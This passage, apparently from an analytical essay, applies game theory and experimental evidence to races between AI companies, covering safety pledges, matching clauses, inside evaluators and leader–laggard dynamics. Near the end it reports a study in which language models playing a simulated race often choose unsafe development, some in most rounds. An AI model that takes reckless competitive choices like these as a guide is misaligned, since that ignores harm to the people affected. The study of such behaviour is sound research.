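| 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

At θ = 0 and w = 1, joint restraint is still an equilibrium under common knowledge, but small doubts make both companies race. If θ began at 0.5, a clause that removed only a quarter of the penalty for going first would be enough to cause this, even if nobody thought the clause made racing attractive in itself.

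When w is below 0.5, however, the companies would still hold back even if a clause removed the whole disadvantage of going first. So the critics' argument about reputation depends heavily on how long leads last. The evidence on leads suggested that w is roughly 0.2 to 0.7, a range that falls on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't settle their argument.

A clause might also speed up a company's response, which makes restraint easier. The earlier estimates allowed two weeks for internal approval, the only step that a written clause can shorten. With w at 0.5, saving the full two weeks would lower the cutoff by about 0.08. If the clause also lowered θ by more than 0.08, it would do more harm than good, at least on these numbers. A drop of 0.08 is 4% of the difference between joint restraint and joint racing, so even a fairly small reputational effect could outweigh the gain in speed. For a clause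 like OpenAI's, the effect could still be smaller than that, since a company that moved first would be breaking the clause.

The number of companies also matters if restraint is worthwhile only when all of them hold back. With four rivals, Morris and Shin's rule assigns equal probability to every number of them holding back, from zero to four, so the chance that all four do is one in five. That is exactly the chance a company needs to justify restraint when there is no lasting lead and θ is 0. The cutoff therefore rises from −0.375 with two companies to −0.17 with three and 0 with five. At θ = 0, five companies would be exactly at the cutoff, and any drop in reputational cost would lead them to race. But if each additional rival that held back made restraint proportionally more worthwhile, the cutoff would stay at −0.375 for any number of companies.

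### Fear of betrayal in a repeated contest

Morris and Shin acknowledge that repeated play will often let players do better than this. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, studied how much better they can do in games where cooperation continues until either player leaves. He found that small private errors narrow the range of equilibria in such games but sometimes leave more than one.

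An example in his thesis, *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (2007), shows both results. Two partners decide each period whether to stay in a project whose return varies. A partner who leaves while the other stays gains 1, and the one left behind loses 3. If the partners know the returns exactly, the partnership can be worth anything from 5.3 to 9.9 to each of them, depending on which equilibrium they play. If each observes the returns with a tiny private error, the only possible value is 7.4. But when returns vary much less from one period to the next, there are two stable outcomes even with the errors, worth 5.2 and 9.5.

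When returns hardly vary, Chassang finds that cooperation survives small private doubts only if the value of continuing to cooperate exceeds the temptation to defect plus the loss from trusting a partner who defects. Without those doubts, the value of continuing only has to exceed the temptation.

The repeated version of the worked game passes the test comfortably, because over an average of four rounds a company loses 4 by betraying a matching rival and only 1 by trusting one that races. In the earlier example of a company whose staff and investors leave after a betrayal, trusting a rival that races loses the company 8 instead of 1, and both companies race from the start. Neither is tempted to betray a matching rival, which would still lose it 4, so they race only because each fears that the other will.

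In Chassang's model, the fear of being left behind affects the outcome even though betrayals hardly ever happen when the errors are small. It can also reverse the predicted effect of wealth. Without this fear, under common assumptions about how people treat risk, wealth makes cooperation harder because the rich care less about the extra income. With the fear, wealth makes cooperation easier if the loss from being left behind is large enough, because that loss hurts a poor partner more. For AI companies, this would mean that two firms short of cash are less likely to restrain themselves together than one would expect from their payoffs from racing.

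*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) applies the same reasoning to armed groups. It separates the predatory motive for war (what a group gains by attacking a peaceful opponent) from the preemptive motive (what it saves by not waiting to be attacked). If both groups know the benefits of peace exactly, only the predatory motive matters, and more weapons always make peace easier to keep because they make war more painful. If the groups' estimates differ slightly, the preemptive motive matters too. More weapons can then cause war if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker.

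A more dangerous race could affect companies in the same way. Suppose new capabilities lower the value of racing first from 2 to 1.5, of joint racing from 1 to 0.8, and of matching a racer from 0.75 to −1. The belief threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.55, and with small doubts both companies race, even though racing first is worth less than before. Greater danger can therefore make companies more or less careful, depending on whether it falls mainly on the company that races first or on the one that waited.

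Chassang and Padró i Miquel found two exceptions to this. Peace is easiest to keep when weapons are enormously destructive, because attacking first no longer helps much if everyone is ruined anyway. Very unequal weapons can also help, because the stronger side has little to fear from waiting and the weaker side gains little by striking first. The weaker side must still keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

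They also considered peacekeepers who arrive late. When groups have exact knowledge, a promise of late intervention makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment for attacking. The worked game has the same problem. If a regulator stopped any race after six months and restored joint restraint, a company that raced first would get 5 for three months, 1 for the next three and 3 for the rest of the year. Its total would be 3, the same as for restraint, so the threat of a race would no longer deter it. When groups have private doubts, late intervention can still help if the victim of the first attack keeps falling further behind, because the promise of rescue makes waiting less frightening. In the worked game, the company left behind catches up after three months, so it needs rescue much less.

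*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that the possibility of a game ending permanently can make a reputation useless, even for a patient player whose every action is visible. Years of visible restraint might therefore fail to persuade a company's rivals to trust it. The paper also identifies conditions under which a reputation keeps its full value.

### How far to trust the single cutoff

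Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, writes that global games have strong experimental support, citing Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and Elbittar and colleagues (2014). Chassang's thesis makes the more modest claim that risk dominance often predicts behavior in one-off coordination experiments better than the assumption that people reach the best equilibrium.

In the Brown University stag hunts described earlier, students did not simply switch from stag to hare once the belief threshold passed one half. They knew their payoffs exactly, so the experiment tests the even-odds rule and not the spread of doubt that is supposed to produce it. Still, their behavior was less precise than the theory, which gives a cutoff to two decimal places.

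The result also depends on what the companies are unsure about. In the e-mail example, doubt led to racing because B, if it heard nothing, thought A was probably racing. Suppose instead that the tests might show the method to be so dangerous that holding back is best whatever the other company does, and that A sends its message only if the companies are in the stag hunt. Each message is also much more reliable than the one before, with failure rates of 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on. If B hears nothing, it is now 91% sure that A is holding back, so it holds back too. If A gets no reply, it is 85% sure that B heard nothing and is holding back, so A also holds back. If B's confirmation gets no answer, B is 84% sure that A never received it and is holding back. Each figure is above the 80% needed, so both companies hold back however many messages arrive, even though the stag hunt is the same one in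 which they raced before.

Carlsson and van Damme's result avoids some of this by assuming one kind of doubt, where each player's estimate has an independent error. Even then, it applies only to two players with two choices. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended it to any number of players and choices. They found that small errors still leave a single outcome, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. Companies can weaken their safeguards by degrees, so they are closer to this general case than to A and B.

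Public information is a bigger problem for the single cutoff. If both companies learn θ from the same reliable source, θ is common knowledge again and both equilibria return. An imperfect source can also bring back multiple equilibria. Suppose both companies see a published estimate of θ with a typical error of 0.1, and each also has a private estimate. A single cutoff is then guaranteed only if the private estimates have typical errors below about 0.03. Otherwise there may be several cutoffs, and a company's best choice depends on which one it expects its rival to use.

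Several equilibria can also return as players learn from events. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a regime that falls if enough people attack it, and lets them attack more than once. When the regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is stronger than some had thought. This shared knowledge can produce several equilibria even if a single round would have had only one. Similarly, if an industry's safeguards survived a scare, its companies would learn that restraint is stronger than some had thought.

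How much this matters for AI companies depends on which payoff they are unsure about. They learn a good deal about θ from news coverage, staff protests and new laws, which all of them can see. They know much less about each other's research, so doubts about the lasting lead are mostly private. Morris and Shin argue that public news matters both because a company learns about the payoffs from it and because the company learns what its rivals have just learned. They use this to explain why financial markets react so strongly when a central bank merely repeats a well-known policy.

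## Whether a costless public pledge can be believed

A company's public announcement reaches every rival at once, but the company chooses what to announce and may gain from being believed. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds nobody. A pledge to keep safeguards for as long as a rival does is close to cheap talk, except that breaking it would damage the company's reputation.

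Costless claims can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one job suited to each. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

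### Two tests for a pledge

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to follow through once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

Economists disagree about whether a pledge should be believed just because it is self-committing. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes Joseph Farrell as holding that it should, and Robert Aumann as holding that it must be self-signaling too. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann used a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a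 hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting hare. But someone who plans to hunt hare also wants his partner to hunt stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would therefore make the same promise as an honest stag hunter, so Aumann concluded that the players can't learn anything from an agreement to hunt stag about what they will do.

In a 1988 passage quoted in Charness's *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), Farrell called Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses his move before his message, but thought matters were unclear if the message comes first. Farrell and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of the argument but still expected talk to help a good deal in getting the hunters to hunt stag.

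In the worked game, a matching pledge is self-committing, because a company gets 3 by matching and 2 by racing if its rival believes the pledge. The pledge isn't self-signaling, because a company that plans to race also wants its rival to believe it. That company gets 2 if its rival matches and 1 if its rival races. Its gain from a false pledge is 4λ, which is 1 with the usual three-month response and disappears only if the rival responds instantly. A lasting lead of w = 1 raises the gain to 1.75. Skyrms's hare hunters have no such motive to lie, because they get 3 whatever their partners do.

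Farrell and Rabin discuss an offer much like the matching clause. One of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," meaning that each will hold back until the other cheats. This offer also fails the second test, because a firm that plans to cheat gains while its rival holds back. They add that it would pass if the punishment left the cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if neither firm had tried to cooperate. In the worked game, a race after a broken pledge is worth 1 a year to the company that broke it, and it would have to be worth less than about −0.33 for the pledge to pass. Still, antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices in this way, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support the law.

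### What happens when players can send messages

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested a stag hunt in which a player who chose hare earned 800 points whatever the other player did. Two stag hunters got 1,000 each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. Charness reports that both players hunted stag 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce a choice, and 90% when both could. These figures come from the second half of each session. In the first half, one-way messages had produced joint stag hunting 65% of the time, so their effect seems to have faded a little.

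That game avoids Aumann's objection, since a hare hunter there gains nothing by deceiving a partner. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with one that is open to the objection, in which a hare hunter earned 700 if the other player also hunted hare and 900 if the other hunted stag. They recruited 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds with a different partner each time. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer before choosing.

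More than 80% of the announcements in each game were for stag. When both players announced stag, both then hunted it in 137 of 148 cases in the first game, but only 32 of 130 in the second. The belief threshold was slightly higher in the second game (0.88, compared with 0.80), but without messages people had behaved much the same in both games. The difference therefore supports Aumann's explanation.

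Messages in the second game also made it more common for one player to hunt stag while the other hunted hare, which happened 27% of the time without messages and 47% with them. A pledge that rivals only partly believe could similarly leave more companies holding back while a rival races.

Charness got very different results in Barcelona from one-way written messages in three games that all fail Aumann's test. Senders promised to hunt stag 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. He then had some senders choose their action before writing the message, and told everyone so. Most still promised stag, but of six groups, two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon hunted almost nothing but hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

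| Experiment | Messages | Does a hare hunter gain from deceiving a partner? | Both hunted stag without messages | Both hunted stag with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One-way | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Two-way | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Two-way | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Two-way | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
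| Charness | One-way, before the choice | Yes | Under 20% | 86% |
| Charness | One-way, after the choice | Yes | Under 20% | 38% |

Messages increased cooperation in every one of these stag hunts, although the increase was not statistically significant when the messages were written after the choice. Aumann's claim that messages convey nothing is therefore too strong, but his test identifies a real weakness. It is unclear why Barcelona did so much better than Manchester. Charness suggests that two-way messages may be harder to interpret, that a written promise may carry more weight than one on a screen, or that the two groups had different expectations of each other. Written promises weren't enough in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

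For AI companies, a lot depends on whether they keep their pledges as often as the players in Barcelona or those in Manchester. Players who announced stag hunted it 94% of the time in Barcelona and 45% of the time in Manchester's second game. Either rate would be high enough in the worked game, where a company has to be only 20% sure of its rival. With w = 1 it has to be 80% sure, and only Barcelona's rate would be high enough. With four rivals and no lasting lead, the chance that all four keep their pledges has to be at least 20%, and it is 78% at Barcelona's rate and 4% at Manchester's.

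Charness's result on timing also suggests that rivals should trust a pledge more if the company makes it before deciding how to act. A company might promise restraint before it has planned its next model, or after it has trained one without safeguards but not released it. Rivals often can't tell which, so they have reason to treat many pledges as if the company had already decided.

Credible pledges also don't help if players choose not to make them. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which hare hunters did better if their partners hunted hare too, so nobody had a reason to falsely promise to hunt stag. Players kept 18 of their 25 agreements to hunt stag together, but only about half of all announcements were for stag, and players settled on hare. Hunting hare together paid 900 in this game and hunting stag together paid 1,000, so players had little to gain from risking stag.

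### How talk can stop the spread of fear

In these experiments, each player knew the other's payoffs. A company may not know its rival's, and may worry that the rival is one of the few that would race whatever anyone else did. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how such a worry can spread and how cheap talk can contain it. Its model is of states deciding whether to build weapons, but it also fits companies deciding whether to race.

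Each company has its own cost of racing, c, which its rival can't see. If both hold back, each gets 0. Racing alone brings a gain, μ, and holding back while the rival races brings a loss, d. If a company thinks its rival will race with probability p, racing is worth (1 − p)μ − c and holding back is worth −pd. The company therefore races if c is below (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8.

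1. A company with a cost below 0.4 races whatever its rival does. Only 5% of companies are committed racers of this kind.
2. Every other company now knows that its rival will race with a probability of at least 5%. This is enough to make companies with costs up to 0.88 race, which raises the share to 11%.
3. An 11% chance of facing a racer makes companies with costs up to 1.46 race, and the share rises to 18%.
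4. Further rounds raise it to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

Both companies are certain to race, although there is a 90% chance that neither is a committed racer. Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens if the share of companies with costs below c is at least c/d for every possible c, however rare committed racers are. The fear stops spreading if few enough companies have low costs. For example, if the share with costs below c were (c/8)² instead of c/8, it would stop with only about 0.3% of companies racing, though a race would remain possible if everyone expected one.

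A company that admits it is tough frightens its rival into racing, so a tough company would rather pose as peaceful. This is why the obvious remedy, having tough companies identify themselves and the rest promise restraint, fails. Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious arrangement that uses two messages, which they call Hawk and Dove.

| Type of company | Cost of racing | Message | When it holds back |
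|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Low | Dove | Never |
| Fairly tough | Medium | Hawk | If the rival also says Hawk |
| Normal | High | Dove | If the rival also says Dove |

Very tough companies say Dove because they want as many rivals as possible to hold back. Normal companies say it because most rivals are normal too, and saying Hawk would start a race with them. Fairly tough companies care most about matching their rival's choice. They say Hawk because they can then be sure what the rival will do, since a rival that also says Hawk will hold back and one that says Dove will race.

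This removes the fairly tough companies from the group that says Dove. A normal company that hears Dove may still face a very tough rival, but not a fairly tough one, which breaks the chain of fear. With the numbers above, the formulas in Baliga and Sjöström give the following outcomes as μ falls and the share of committed racers falls with it.

| Gain from racing alone (μ) | Share of committed racers | Neither races | Only one races | Both race | Both race without talk |
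|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.125% | 85% | 11% | 4% | 100% |

Talk helps in every row, but joint restraint becomes very likely only if committed racers are extremely rare. Some companies that trust a Dove also get exploited. Baliga and Sjöström show that this exploitation is unavoidable, because a committed racer will never reveal itself if that would put its rival on guard. Their historical example is the 1935 naval accord, in which Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's although Hitler did not intend to keep his treaties.

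Companies might also fail to reach this outcome. In another equilibrium, both hold back only about half the time even when committed racers are very rare, and in yet another, nobody pays attention to the messages. More importantly, Dove is informative only because some companies say Hawk. If customers, employees or the law push every company to publish much the same promise of restraint, the fairly tough companies will publish it too, and the promise will no longer distinguish them from the others.

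### Penalties and costs that separate honest pledges from false ones

A pledge would pass Aumann's test if the penalty for breaking it exceeded the gain from making it falsely. In the worked game, the penalty has to be above 1, or above 1.75 if w is 1. If regulators punished only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be twice as large. As long as nobody punishes honest companies by mistake, the penalty can be high without discouraging sincere pledges.

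The second AI race model by Han and colleagues uses penalties this way. Teams that break a safety agreement risk being slowed down, but teams that refuse to commit can skip precautions without penalty. Han and colleagues chose this rule because they think punishing every unsafe team would suppress risk-taking that benefits society when the danger is low, and a regulator may not know in advance how high the danger is. The rule only requires the regulator to know who promised what and who broke a promise.

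A team's choice about whether to commit can be informative, because refusing warns its rival. But someone must still be willing to punish unsafe teams. In the model, a team that punishes another also slows itself down, and some teams keep their promises but leave the punishing to others. In one set of simulations, punishment cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. AI companies have no obvious way to slow a rival that much, and existing legal penalties are tiny by comparison, so an outside institution would probably have to do the punishing.

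A company can also show that it means its pledge by making a sacrifice up front. Skyrms, in a book chapter also called *Cheap Talk*, describes the idea that some signals work because faking them would take too great a sacrifice. For instance, an antelope that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fast enough to escape.

Suppose companies in the worked game believe a pledge only if it comes with a public sacrifice, and otherwise race, which gives each of them 1. Being believed raises an honest company's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, while a company that plans to race gains only 1. A sacrifice that takes 1.5 from either company would therefore be worthwhile only for the honest one. With w = 1, the sacrifice would have to be between 1.75 and 2. Once w reaches 1.33, the racer gains at least as much from being believed as the honest company does, so no sacrifice that takes the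 same amount from both can distinguish the two.

To build trust this way, the honest company gives up at least half of what it gains from being believed. It would do better with a sacrifice that is harder for a racer to make. Delaying the release of a finished model is a poor choice, since a company could use the model privately and keep training its successor without safeguards. Pausing training would be more convincing if outsiders could check it, because a racer would lose the progress it was racing for.

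### Evaluators and published measures as signals

An honest company loses some secrecy and convenience by letting outsiders watch, but a cheating company loses much more. Amodei wants evaluators inside each frontier company who would verify its commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

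Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to hold back or to race. A's pledge shouldn't change that estimate if A would make it either way. But if evaluators inside A would catch a breach three times in four and report no breach, B should raise its estimate that A is holding back from 50% to 80%. That is just enough for B to hold back when w is 1. If B had started at 20%, the evaluators would have to catch about 94% of breaches for B to reach 80%.

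Evaluators would also make a false pledge less profitable by helping rivals respond sooner. On the earlier estimates, they would cut the response lag for a secret breach from 0.75 to 0.29, which would reduce the gain from a false pledge from 3 to about 1.2. The pledge would still fail Aumann's test, but a much smaller penalty would be enough to make it pass.

The evaluators' silence can reassure rivals only if the company cannot censor them or secretly dismiss them before it starts to race. If the company had to announce a dismissal, rivals would take it as a warning. Evaluators can confirm only what a company is doing now, so a promise about next year would still depend on the evaluators staying at the company.

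Some experimental evidence supports combining promises with observation. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, people played three simple games in which they received a message from their opponent, saw what the opponent had done in the previous round, or learned nothing. Messages and observation each led to more cooperation than no information, and which helped more depended on the game.

Published measures of a company's model capabilities or research speed are weaker evidence of restraint. A company may want to look strong to investors and weak to regulators, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it would overstate or understate the figures. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Crawford and Sobel in which a speaker wants to exaggerate slightly. Listeners can't trust a precise claim but may be able to trust a rough one, because claiming the next category up would exaggerate more than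 the speaker wants. By the same reasoning, a company's statement that it has passed a broad threshold could be more believable than its exact score.

Even an accurate score shows only the least that a company can do, because the company may have a better model that it hasn't tested publicly. The score can therefore prove that a company is ahead but not that it is holding back. Publishing scores could also make restraint harder, because if a rival learned that the lasting lead was 0.67 instead of 0.33, its belief threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.60. A slowdown in published scores would be good evidence of restraint only if someone with access to the unreleased models confirmed that progress on those had slowed too.

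## Companies ahead and companies behind

So far A and B have been interchangeable, but real companies are ahead of or behind one another. If both promise to hold back, they tend to stay in the same order. That suits the leader better than the laggard, so the same matching clause can restrain one company and not the other.

### When restraint freezes the order

Let A be the leader and B the laggard. Joint restraint now gives A 3 + a and B 3 − a, where a is the amount the leader gains and the laggard loses when both stay where they are. The other payoffs of the worked game are unchanged: 2 for racing against a matching rival, 0.75 for matching a racer and 1 for joint racing.

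A loses 1 + a by racing if B matches, but B loses only 1 − a by racing if A matches. Either company still loses 0.25 if it matches a racer instead of racing from the start. The belief threshold is therefore 0.25 / (1.25 + a) for A, the leader, and 0.25 / (1.25 − a) for B, the laggard.

| Value of being ahead (a) | Leader's threshold | Laggard's threshold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
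| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

At a = 0.8, the leader should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the laggard will, while the laggard needs at least a 56% chance that the leader will. At a = 1, the laggard gets 2 from joint restraint, which is a third of the total, and also 2 from racing first, so it will race unless it is certain that the leader will hold back.

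Joint restraint stays risk-dominant as long as the two thresholds sum to less than 1. This follows from Harsanyi and Selten's imaginary observer, who treats every belief a company might hold as equally likely. At a = 0.8, the observer expects the leader to hold back with probability 0.88, above the 0.56 the laggard needs, and the laggard to hold back with probability 0.44, above the 0.12 the leader needs. Both probabilities stay above these thresholds until a reaches about 0.97. A laggard that assumed its rival was equally likely to hold back or not would stop holding back sooner, once a passed 0.75.

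Inequality has a bigger effect if the first racer also keeps a lasting lead. When w is 0.33, racing becomes risk-dominant once a is above 0.56, and the laggard stops holding back altogether once a reaches 0.75. When w is 0.5, two equal companies are exactly at the threshold between restraint and racing, so any inequality tips them towards racing.

These results depend on restraint preserving a ranking that racing could change. If being ahead added 0.8 to A's payoff and being behind subtracted 0.8 from B's whatever the two companies did, the 0.8 would cancel out of every comparison, and both thresholds would return to 0.20. A laggard with no realistic hope of catching up is in roughly that position. The same reasoning helps explain why peace can hold between very unequally armed sides in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

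The leader could also compensate the laggard for accepting its place, perhaps by licensing a model to it or sharing computing power for as long as both held back. A transfer of 0.4 would reduce a from 0.8 to 0.4. The laggard's threshold would fall from 0.56 to 0.29, while the leader's would rise only from 0.12 to 0.15. The leader would still get 3.4 from restraint, far more than the 1 it gets from a joint race. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's offers anything like this, although OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival close to success did.

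### A duty that lasts as long as the lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to make a strong safety argument, and to delay if necessary, while it is well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic is released from this duty if a competitor draws level, even a careful one, but not if a reckless competitor is two years behind.

The duty therefore depends less on trust than the joining clause does. A company with a long lead can delay somewhat for safety work, even if it is certain that its rivals are racing, because the delay shortens its lead without letting them overtake it.

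A company that is behind can expect the leader not to respond to it for a while. Suppose a is 0.8, the contest lasts one year, B needs six months to catch up, and A needs at least that long to complete its safety argument. If B races, A keeps delaying until B has caught up, and then both race. B gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, compared with 2.2 for holding back. If A had been free to respond after the usual three months, B would have got 2 by racing and would have held back. The time B needs to catch up in effect becomes A's response lag. With these payoffs, B gains by racing whenever it needs more than about three and a half months to catch up.

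B can do better still by racing until it draws level with A and then showing convincing restraint. Anthropic's joining clause could then replace the lapsed duty and oblige A to hold back too, if B had a strong safety argument and no other competitor stood in the way. B would get 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, and the two would be restrained as equals. Together, the two commitments therefore reward a laggard for being careful only after it has caught up.

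The figures overstate what B would gain by racing alone, since a company six months behind would gain less than a level competitor. They also assume that A's safety work is slow. A can end the delay at any time by producing a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if it does so in two months, it keeps most of its lead. Under the commitment, a company that expects to lead therefore has good reason to do its safety work early.

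B also has a reason to look weak. The duty begins only on clear evidence that no competitor is close, so a rival that says nothing about its progress may leave A unsure and therefore free of the duty. A rival that is behind and wants A to wait does better to publish unimpressive results and keep its best model inside the company. A can't take those results at face value, just as it can't with a pledge of restraint.

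A leader that wants to go ahead has the opposite incentive, to conclude that its rivals are close behind. Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The duty starts only with clear evidence but can end with a change of belief. If leads are as short as Amodei says, it might never start. A company could sincerely believe that leads are short and still find that belief convenient. It could also avoid the duty by judging that its models were not yet highly capable.

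Saying that rivals are close also helps a leader defend a decision to go ahead, because it is easier to argue that its models add little risk when other companies' models are nearly as good. But a company selling shares wants investors to think it is far ahead, so a leader may find it awkward to make both claims.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lead had really disappeared. Anthropic leaves judgment calls about the policy's meaning to its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review does not cover "substantive outcomes", which would presumably include whether the lead was gone. Evaluators working inside several companies might be able to tell, if the companies let them compare what they had seen.

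### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people who fall behind take more risks. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points per round, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after every round from the fifth onward, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

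The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk, however often they had played unsafe.

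Suppose first that each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. On average, two safe players get 59 each, and a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets 5.4. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that joint safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least about 0.515, and that joint unsafe play is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at most about 0.921. Between those values, the race is a stag hunt. The belief thresholds below follow from their payoffs, and the last column covers choices from the second round on.

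| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Belief threshold for safety | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.03 | 56% |

At 10% the players are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 90%, a player choosing between the two fixed plans should choose the safe one if it sees at least a 3% chance that its rival will. The participants hardly reacted to this difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, also did not predict how often they played unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was somewhat less safe than the other two.

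Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Players who began the race with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. The response to rivals is encouraging for the argument that matching deters, because deterrence depends on a company expecting a response, but it also means that one unsafe move can lead to a run of them.

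The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. The researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis of that type, the effects of the rival's last move and of position both just missed significance.

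The true effect of falling behind could be larger than this. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so habitually reckless players tend to end up in front, and leaders look less careful than they would if only their position affected their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. Assigning head starts at random would separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of their habits.

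To interpret the results, they built a model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The copying strategy that starts safe resembles a relaxation clause, and the one that starts unsafe resembles a joining clause.

Constant safety is never an equilibrium once the copying strategies are available, because a rival can play unsafe once and safe from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90%, the unsafe move carries a 10% chance of a setback, so the plan is worth about 99, compared with 59 for a tie. At the two lower levels of risk, the equilibria consist of constantly unsafe players and copiers that start unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy. That strategy does well against an unsafe rival because it stays half a step behind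 throughout, so it never wins and never faces the setback.

In simulations where players strongly favor the strategies with the highest payoffs, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and almost none at 90%, but the participants didn't play this way. Fernández Domingos and Han came close to the participants' behavior by making imitation of success very weak and adding more random switching. But players who chose among the four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time at every level of risk, so we can't learn much from such a fit about why people acted as they did.

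The experiment is also a poor guide to catastrophe because the setback hits only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins. A trailing player who turns reckless risks nothing unless it catches up, so recklessness is less risky for it than for a company that an accident could destroy whether it was ahead or behind.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. The rate was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and 56% for the human participants. Behavior varied widely among the people but little within each model.

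The rival's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but the best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players. Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five players. The table compares the share of unsafe choices among leaders, including players tied for first, with the share among the rest. In the middle row, the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks.

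| Model and prompt | Leader | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

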